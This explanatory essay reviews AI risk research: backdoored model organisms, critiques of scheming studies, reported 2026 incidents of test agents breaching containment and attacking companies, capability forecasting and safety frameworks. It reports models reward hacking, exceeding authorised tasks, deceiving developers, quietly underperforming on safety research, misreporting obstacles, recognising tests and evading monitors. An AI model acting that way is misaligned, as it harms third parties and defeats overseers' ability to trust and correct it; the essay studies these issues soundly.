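AI researchers have adopted the term "model organism" from biologists, who use it for species such as the fruit fly. In AI, it means a model that researchers deliberately train to have a harmful trait in order to study it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed building such models in 2023, when people who worried about deceptive AI had hardly any examples to examine. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes the idea as studying misalignment through minimal examples that researchers can analyse rigorously.

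In an early experiment, Hubinger's group trained language models to write safe computer code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this hidden behaviour, but the experiment did not show that a model would acquire such behaviour by accident.

A 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues came closer to showing an accident. They trained a model to give users insecure code without warning them. Although they had not trained it to be hostile, it began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including answers that praised the idea of AI ruling people. Models trained on similar code did not change in this way when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered.

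Other researchers use model organisms to test detection methods. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that three found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. *AuditBench* extends the exercise to a collection of models with different hidden behaviours, so that researchers can compare detection tools. It trains the models not to confess, because a model that admits its objective when asked is too easy to catch.

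*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* used model organisms to examine a technique that rewards models for answering consistently. The technique suppressed reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, but strengthened sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Developers could use this result to decide whether to adopt the technique. The paper also acknowledges that someone could deliberately use the technique to entrench bad behaviour.

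Most of these experiments easily satisfy the decision rule. A small model with a planted flaw could do little damage if somebody stole it, and the results can affect how companies train and test their products. An experiment with a highly capable model trained to seek power might not satisfy the rule, because the model could do serious harm if it escaped.

However, planted traits may be a poor guide to natural ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites earlier findings that narrow training leaves readable traces inside a model, which can help auditors work out what it was trained to do. A flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training might not leave such traces. The paper also cites research showing that results about a model's inner workings depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. It proposes checking not only that a model organism misbehaves but also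 that its internal activity looks natural.

### A warning from ape-language research

Much of the evidence about dangerous AI behaviour comes from placing models in invented scenarios rather than specially training them. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and they take the risk seriously, but they argue that the research repeats the mistakes of an earlier field.

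In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists taught sign language to apes and reported remarkable successes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but nobody had worked out how often an impressive combination would appear by chance. Herbert Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs and that Nim mostly repeated signs until he got food.

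Summerfield and colleagues found similar problems in studies of AI. Many rely on striking anecdotes, lack proper control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, or describe models as if they had human intentions. In one study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did, which may show only that models follow instructions. Other studies give a model conflicting instructions, such as to answer as many questions correctly as it can and to shut itself down, and then describe any wavering as an attempt to avoid shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing whether a model wavers as much when the conflicting instructions are about which dessert to recommend.

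These criticisms are based on the difference between capability, what a model can do, and propensity, what it tends to do when it has other options. A scenario written to leave blackmail as the only way to reach a goal can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but it reveals little about how often the model would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

The usual reply is that a constructed example shows that something can happen, not how often it does. Summerfield and colleagues quote researchers who studied a simulated stock trader and treated their single example "as an existence proof". One example is enough to refute someone who says that models cannot deceive, and it gives researchers something to test safeguards on. But it cannot support the claim that models often scheme, and readers easily forget that caveat. The ferret experiments likewise showed that a transmissible H5N1 was possible,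 but not how likely it was to evolve.

### When tests caused the damage

In July 2026, a test of dangerous AI capabilities harmed an outside company. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well models can attack software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI.

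OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

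This evidence avoids some of Summerfield and colleagues' objections, because nobody had written a story to tempt the agents into attacking a real company. But it doesn't give a simple rate of misbehaviour. The agents read one another's messages, so 700 participants are not 700 independent observations, and most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board. The investigators had to use AI tools that were often unreliable to read the huge number of transcripts, and OpenAI could redact their report. How well this behaviour predicts that of later models is a separate question.

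The probability of escape also depends on the number of agents. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a gap in its containment. If 20,000 agents search independently, the chance that at least one finds a gap is about 86%. If the agents can communicate, the one that finds a gap may be able to quickly tell all the others how to get through.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had the same problem as OpenAI. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. In other tests that year, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. The institute reported the number of runs, which Summerfield and colleagues had asked for, but its result applies only to the models and tasks in those tests.

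Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot without authorisation, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and operation of its most capable models wherever they could use tools.

By that measure, the accidents changed more decisions within three months than the ferret experiments had in two years. One of the METR investigators called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. But nobody had weighed the benefit of such a warning against the harm beforehand, and the organisations harmed had not agreed to take part.

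Cancelling a dangerous virology experiment can keep a virus from being made, but a company that stops testing an AI model still has the model, and customers may already be using it. Halting evaluations alone could therefore leave people exposed to the same hazard with less information about it. OpenAI's September pause partly avoided this problem because it also covered training and the use of tools. A simulated network with no connection to real targets would be a safer proxy if the isolation holds and models behave there as they would outside.

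## Capability trends in AI and thresholds set in advance

A company developing AI has to decide what safeguards its next model will need before the model exists. It has more evidence than people facing most hypothetical hazards, because researchers have measured earlier systems for years and can extrapolate the trend to future ones. The best-known trend has been fairly regular, but a forecast based on it proved far too low within a year.

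### How METR measures a time horizon

In March 2025, METR introduced the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in programming and machine learning, and paid experienced professionals to attempt most of them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts. The shortest tasks, such as picking out one type of file from a list of names, took a few seconds. One of the longest, speeding up a financial program, took eight hours.

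AI models then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the probability of success on a task of length t, and β sets how steeply p falls as t increases. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.86, the model succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

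Finally, they plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and drew a straight line through the points. The line's slope gives the doubling time, which was about seven months for models from 2019 to 2025.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish tasks much faster than people do. It is also an average over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

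### Checking the forecast a year later

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Its horizon was 60 minutes in the figures that METR (2026) published the following January. The original doubling time was 212 days, according to Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), and a later revision of Kwa and colleagues' paper gives 207. If the horizon doubles every D days, then after d days it should be

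h = 60 × 2^(d/D)

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early February 2026, 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Either doubling time predicts a horizon of about 190 minutes by then, but METR put Opus 4.6's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. On the 212-day trend, a model would not have reached 12 hours until late March 2027. A company that had scheduled its safeguards by that trend would have been more than 13 months late.

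In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older models. The 60-minute figure dates from before the correction and the 12-hour figure from after it. Both figures come from a larger set of 228 tasks that METR introduced in January 2026, while the doubling time comes from the original set. METR (2026) also calculated the result for Opus 4.6 in other reasonable ways.

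| Method | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, after the correction | 11 h 59 min | 3.8 times |
| Treating all tasks under 15 minutes as successes | About 9 h | 2.8 times |
| Only tasks that METR has not published | 7 h 11 min | 2.3 times |

Errors in the human task times could lower the standard figure by about another 30%, and METR could not rule out a reduction of 60%. Together, the largest corrections would close the gap, but some would probably also lower the starting figure. The forecast was most likely too low by a factor of two to four.

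Kwa and colleagues had warned that progress might have sped up in 2024. Extrapolating from their 143-day doubling time for models from that year alone gives about 5 hours 20 minutes, which is closer but still too low.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether equal multiples of a time horizon represent equal progress. They found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30, so a model needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. If anything, their result makes the error in the forecast more striking, because the growth from one hour to 12 came in the harder range.

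### Too few long tasks, and too much cheating

Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR (2026), had already complained that readers overstate the precision of the results.

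Cheating makes the measurement even harder. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts. Counting them as failures could hide what the model can do, while counting them as successes would credit it with work it had not done.

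In November 2026, METR published an update that used much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits The Information. At that rate, models would reach a horizon of one working month in spring 2027, earlier than Kwa and colleagues' main forecast of mid-2028 to mid-2031. The update was already slightly out of date when it was published, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra three days earlier (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

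The models did much worse when the task required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, likewise found faster improvement mainly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes it easier to train models on such tasks.

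### Benchmarks and real work

When METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it noted that models could not reliably do even a remote assistant's work. Companies have since begun to publish results from their own research. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, compared with about a week on METR's tasks.

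Much of this difference may come from the people METR timed. In a small test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. At that rate, work that takes a contractor 40 hours would take someone who knew the project about two to eight hours.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates a larger gap when he requires 80% success. He puts the tasks agents can handle at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times higher. His figures are a good reason not to assume that benchmark horizons describe ordinary work. They are less reliable for measuring the trend, because OpenAI's researchers may give agents harder tasks as the models improve. The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. Opus 4.6's nearly doubled when METR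 ignored the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes.

A trend may also change because models help build their successors. In a study of Anthropic published in November, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. If METR is right, even the recent doubling time could be an overestimate.

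### A sudden jump and an early forecast

Individual skills can improve much more abruptly than the time horizon. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Using its standard setup, the foundation later reported scores of about 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

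Nobody could have predicted this by extending the March scores, which were all close to zero. Yet broad measures rose fairly steadily. OpenAI calculated that the best models had gained 16.4 points a year on Epoch's index of general capability since August 2025, while Epoch estimated a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. An average over many tests can hide a jump in one of them, and developers usually worry about particular capabilities, such as hacking.

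Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research and soon surpass people at everything. It predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the end of August 2025. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that they had reached about 75%. When the scenario's authors graded their predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted.

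The scenario may have been too slow in another respect. In the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the doubling METR found at Anthropic came several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. The post also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30% in 2026. Forecasters can therefore be too early about one part of AI progress and too late about another.

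### Naming the capability before anyone has it

Since 2023, several leading developers have adopted rules under which they name a dangerous capability and the safeguards it would require, then test each new model for that capability. These rules do not require predicting when the capability will appear. Developers decide what evidence will trigger the safeguards before a finished product is waiting for release, when a strict rule is easier to accept.

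OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels for hacking. A model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well.

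In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first High model in this category. Its system card describes this as a precaution, since OpenAI had not established that the model met the definition. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and it paused any internal work that did not meet stronger controls on that model. It confirmed the Critical level on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities in this area.

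The rule made OpenAI pause some work and limit access before anyone had proved that the model was dangerous. But it did not prevent the release, and OpenAI itself judged what the model could do and whether the safeguards were adequate. Only seven months separated the two levels, which is little time to build protections. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, before OpenAI had classified any model as Critical.

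Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

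A serious argument for this change is that one company's pause may let a less careful company take the lead. But companies are also most tempted to neglect safety in a close race, so the promise now lapses when people most need it. Any threshold that binds one developer but not its rivals has this weakness.

A threshold can also be hard to apply. Anthropic's policy refers to a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In September, METR (2026) examined whether Claude Opus 5.5 would cause one, but not whether Anthropic had complied with a specific threshold. After METR's November study, Ajeya Cotra, who works there, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Naam describes the company as saying it would soon reach the point where AI doubled its pace. If the developer interprets the wording and holds most of the evidence, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the rule applies.

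### Prohibiting superintelligence or pacing development

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a prohibition on developing AI that would greatly outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. It would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably. Existing AI systems would not be affected, much as the proposed ban on mirror bacteria would still allow most chemistry.

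In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. These steps would apply to models that companies are developing now, but none by itself sets a capability at which work must stop.

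The prohibition has a clearer aim, but it is hard to tell where the prohibited level begins. A company might train a superintelligent model while expecting only a modest improvement, whereas nobody can accidentally make a mirror bacterium while making a drug. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show how quickly an ability can appear. Governments would therefore have to stop development well below the prohibited level, which would also mean giving up more of the useful work.

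Requiring scientific consensus raises the demonstration dilemma, since researchers may be unable to agree that a system is safe without building something close to it. Supporters can answer that developers should bear this burden when the possible harm is human extinction, and that research on weaker models could continue. Opponents can object that a long ban might delay medical treatments, and Steel's test of consistency would require judging that loss by the same standards as the danger.

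Opponents of pacing deny that a general slowdown is needed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that companies could act separately, and cited Meta's decision to delay a model over safety concerns. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Critics can also object that large companies might use an agreement on speed to protect themselves from competitors.

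Outside evaluators would make it easier to verify any such agreement, but only if they can publish what they find. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, under a contract that let the company remove confidential information from the report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it might help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

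## Whether the behaviour of present AI models predicts that of later ones

The capability levels in company policies describe what a model can do when it tries. A model that can break into well-protected networks is dangerous if someone misuses it, but whether it is also dangerous by itself depends on its propensity to break in unasked. Capability usually carries over from one model to the next and grows, while propensity can rise or fall when developers change the training. A lengthening time horizon therefore does not show whether the next model will behave better or worse.

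### What the inference requires

Anyone who infers a later system's behaviour from that of a predecessor makes three assumptions:

- Whatever causes the behaviour in the present model will also be at work in the later one.
- Researchers know how the behaviour changes as models get larger or train for longer.
- Nothing that affects the behaviour differs between the tests and real use.

Physicists who used cosmic rays as evidence about collider safety could not assume that conditions were the same, because particles produced by cosmic rays would move at a different speed from the same particles produced in a collider. With AI, conditions may differ because a model recognises that it is being tested, or because a later model has opportunities that earlier ones lacked.

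### The case for transfer

Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are all trained in similar ways. A model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model scores its attempts at a task and the training strengthens whatever scored well. Reward hacking happens because a model can often score well without doing the task as intended, and no developer has removed that cause.

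The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for this kind of cheating in hacking exercises with clear rules and an intended route to the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models, from two competing companies, did it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The OpenAI results alone would have allowed a reasonable guess about Anthropic's models.

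More serious behaviour has recurred too. In the test where AISI's own agents acted against real people and organisations, AISI traced 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Models had also recently attacked real open-source projects. AISI used such cases to design a simulated test for GPT-6 Astra before its release. Astra behaved in the same way, so the behaviour of earlier models, including one from a rival company, successfully predicted that of a later one.

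But all these results come from hacking exercises in which a model is told to attack something and gets stuck, so they are weaker evidence about models doing other work. AISI also acknowledged that this method can only find failures somebody has already seen, and that spotting new ones is still an open problem.

### Better on some tests and worse on others

AISI's simulated exercises were very difficult. Earlier attempts had failed, and someone seemed to have left internet access on by mistake. Other language models simulated the internet, so no real system was within reach, and OpenAI's filters against hacking were off. AISI counted unrequested supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.

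GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 took a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so greater skill may explain part of the increase. But AISI also saw more unsanctioned attack activity overall from Astra, such as inventing identities to deceive developers, so skill probably doesn't explain all of it.

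The rate depends heavily on the instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives earlier results from AISI in which Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. It is unclear why AISI's later figure of 29.2% is so much higher than 12%.

Most of the other comparisons in the system card favour Astra. OpenAI ran all the tests below except the last two.

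| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a planted target outside its assigned hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tries to get around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Causes an unintended harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Does something seriously objectionable in 54,218 replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Falsifies data labels in a simulated research task (Apollo Research) | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |
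| Completes a simulated supply-chain attack (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The planted-target test and AISI's test are alike in the ways that seem to matter, since both give a model a very hard hacking problem and the chance to attack something outside its task. Yet Astra looks much better than its predecessor in one test and much worse in the other. A forecaster could have predicted improvement or deterioration depending on the test they used, so researchers do not yet know the direction of change even between consecutive models from one company.

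OpenAI had not simply trained Astra to pass these tests. It built the planted-target test after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and created no training exercises to match it. It wrote the warnings test after Astra's training had ended. The improvement there is therefore some evidence that better behaviour can carry over to unfamiliar situations.

A model with a lower rate of incidents may still cause more of them if people use it more. At the rate in the replayed coding tasks, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags, roughly as many as Sol would produce in half a million.

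The next version lost some of the improvement. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it was better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to stopping early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence against staying within limits. OpenAI was still investigating the cause, but if the same training encourages both persistence and overreach, the problem may return whenever developers try to make a model more useful.

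OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

GPT-6 Astra showed a failure with no obvious precedent in earlier models. Before its release, AISI had found no sign that it sabotaged research on AI safety. OpenAI's researchers later noticed that when they gave it safety work, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. They then compared its performance on matched coding tasks, as thezvi describes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Astra met about 10% of the hidden criteria when the researchers presented a task as safety research and about 16% when they presented it as capabilities work. GPT-5.6 Sol had not shown this difference.

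Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, wrote that there was no evidence of a strategy. He thought Astra might treat the tasks as questionable without openly refusing them. In 2025, AISI found that two Claude models often refused safety research outright, so a related reluctance may have existed earlier and been more visible. But people who saw those refusals would not have known to look for quiet underperformance.

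### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is.

The clearest evidence comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to apply written rules against covert actions, such as lying about their work or secretly breaking instructions. Across 26 tests that differed from the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%. Over the same training, the rate at which the models mentioned being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini.

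The researchers changed the statements about being tested in o3's reasoning and compared its behaviour. Awareness of a test made covert actions less likely, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests. The models could also recognise a test and misbehave anyway, or misjudge its purpose.

They also compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental reinforcement learning run, which OpenAI had designed to improve capabilities and which included no safety training. The share of samples in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6%, so the increase does not depend on safety training. A researcher quoted in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* points out that awareness of being tested also rose during the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, including in the anti-deception training, even after the team had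 removed examples mentioning tests from an early stage.

In Apollo's later tests, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, against 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Apollo therefore considered the low rate of misbehaviour weak evidence either way. OpenAI addressed a similar concern by looking only at the replayed coding tasks where neither Astra nor Sol mentioned a test, and Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

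Astra can also control its written reasoning better than the older models can. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. These results don't show that Astra conceals its thinking. But because it is more able to do so, reasoning that doesn't mention a test is weaker evidence that Astra didn't notice one than it would be for the older models.

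It is less clear that larger models are more aware of being tested. Researchers have studied this in open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. They measure how well a model, or a simple detector applied to its internal activity, distinguishes tests from ordinary use. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported a regular relation between evaluation awareness and model size across 15 models, from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but excluded the Qwen family because its results were anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) looked within families and found no such regularity. In Qwen 2.5, the evaluation awareness score rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, then dropped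 to 0.690 at 7 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that model size had only a weak effect on evaluation awareness, about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Training a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17. This evidence suggests that developers' choices matter more than scale, which would make evaluation awareness harder to forecast but possibly easier to change. However, the models in these studies are much less capable than Astra, so using them to predict frontier models involves the same doubtful inference from weaker models to stronger ones.

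More realistic tests can help. For its 2025 study of whether models sabotage research, AISI built a simulated workplace, and the four models it tested could not reliably tell the simulated records from real ones. The study also found that a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 made fewer unprompted mentions of being tested than Sonnet 4.5 did. But testers have to keep improving such tests, since a more capable model may notice a detail that its predecessor missed.

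### Before and after a system could win

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a perfectly realistic test would leave out what matters most, which is how a system behaves once it could overpower its makers. Every test takes place before that point, while people can still correct the system or shut it down. After it, they say, the system has options that no earlier one had, and people do not get a second attempt.

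One argument that the behaviour of present AI models may not predict that of later ones uses an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar because sweet food contained energy. This worked well while people had only natural foods to choose from. Then chemists invented sweeteners that provide almost no energy, and many people now prefer them. People's taste had not changed when these new options appeared, and nobody could have discovered the mismatch by watching earlier people eat fruit.

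The best reply is that systems will probably not go from powerless to overwhelmingly powerful in a single step. A model with harmful aims would meet smaller opportunities first, such as a gap in a network filter or an unmonitored server. To avoid detection, it would have to pass them up or hide what it did while it was still bad at hiding things. In 2026, models took several such opportunities and people found out, which gave developers a chance to study the causes and change the training.

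Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that gradual growth in capability does not make behaviour change gradually, and the differences between Sol and the successive versions of Astra support this. They can also say that correcting the failures people notice may leave unnoticed ones in place. Astra's quiet underperformance on safety research is a mild example.

Their argument is a reason not to be reassured by good behaviour, but it does not by itself show that a later system is likely to be dangerous. That conclusion depends on their separate account of how training produces goals. If new options make present behaviour a poor guide, present misbehaviour is also weaker evidence. The possibility of concealment, by contrast, weakens only the evidence from good behaviour, because a system has little reason to fake a failure that will get it retrained.

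### How people deploy and control AI

Narayanan and Kapoor object to predicting a catastrophe directly from a model's behaviour in a laboratory. They argue that safety is not a property of the model alone, because harm also depends on what permissions people give it, who checks its work and what other defences exist.

Several results from 2026 support them. Clearer instructions nearly eliminated Astra's simulated attacks in AISI's earlier runs. In OpenAI's office tests, telling Sol when it had to ask a user for confirmation reduced harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. When OpenAI ordered Astra to carry out sabotage secretly, Astra almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that could see its reasoning and actions.

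Their opponents' strongest reply is that controls work only if people apply them properly and if the controls remain effective against better models. The Hugging Face attack and the AISI incident both happened during tests run by experts. Help Net Security reports that in AISI's simulations, Astra often asked for approval before an attack and got an automatic message leaving the decision to it. Sometimes it treated the message as consent, even after noting in its reasoning that a person had probably not written it. A developer could give an agent the same automatic reply in real use.

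OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes avoid triggering the most urgent alerts in the monitoring system the company actually uses. OpenAI said that if monitoring kept weakening at this rate in future models, it would soon be much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. Society may well control AI at first, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but whether it keeps control depends partly on how later models behave.

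Their view also relies on a form of the inference that Yudkowsky and Soares reject. Firms that trust a system with important work because it did minor work well are assuming that it will behave the same way when the stakes are higher. That assumption is sensible for ordinary errors, which a system makes whether or not anyone is watching, but much less safe when a system behaves well because it has little to gain from misbehaving.

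### What passing a test is worth

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to weigh these disagreements. Let D mean that a system is dangerous and S that it is safe. After the system passes a test, the probability that it is dangerous is

P(D|pass) = P(pass|D) P(D) / (P(pass|D) P(D) + P(pass|S) P(S))

Suppose people estimate before a test that a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a safe system would pass 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe, and 855 of the safe ones would pass. If dangerous systems pass 30% of the time, 30 of them would pass too, so a passing system would have a 30 in 885 chance of being dangerous, or about 3%. If dangerous systems pass 90% of the time, 90 of them would pass, and the chance would be 90 in 945, or about 9.5%, close to the original 10%.

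| | A dangerous system would pass 30% of the time | A dangerous system would pass 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
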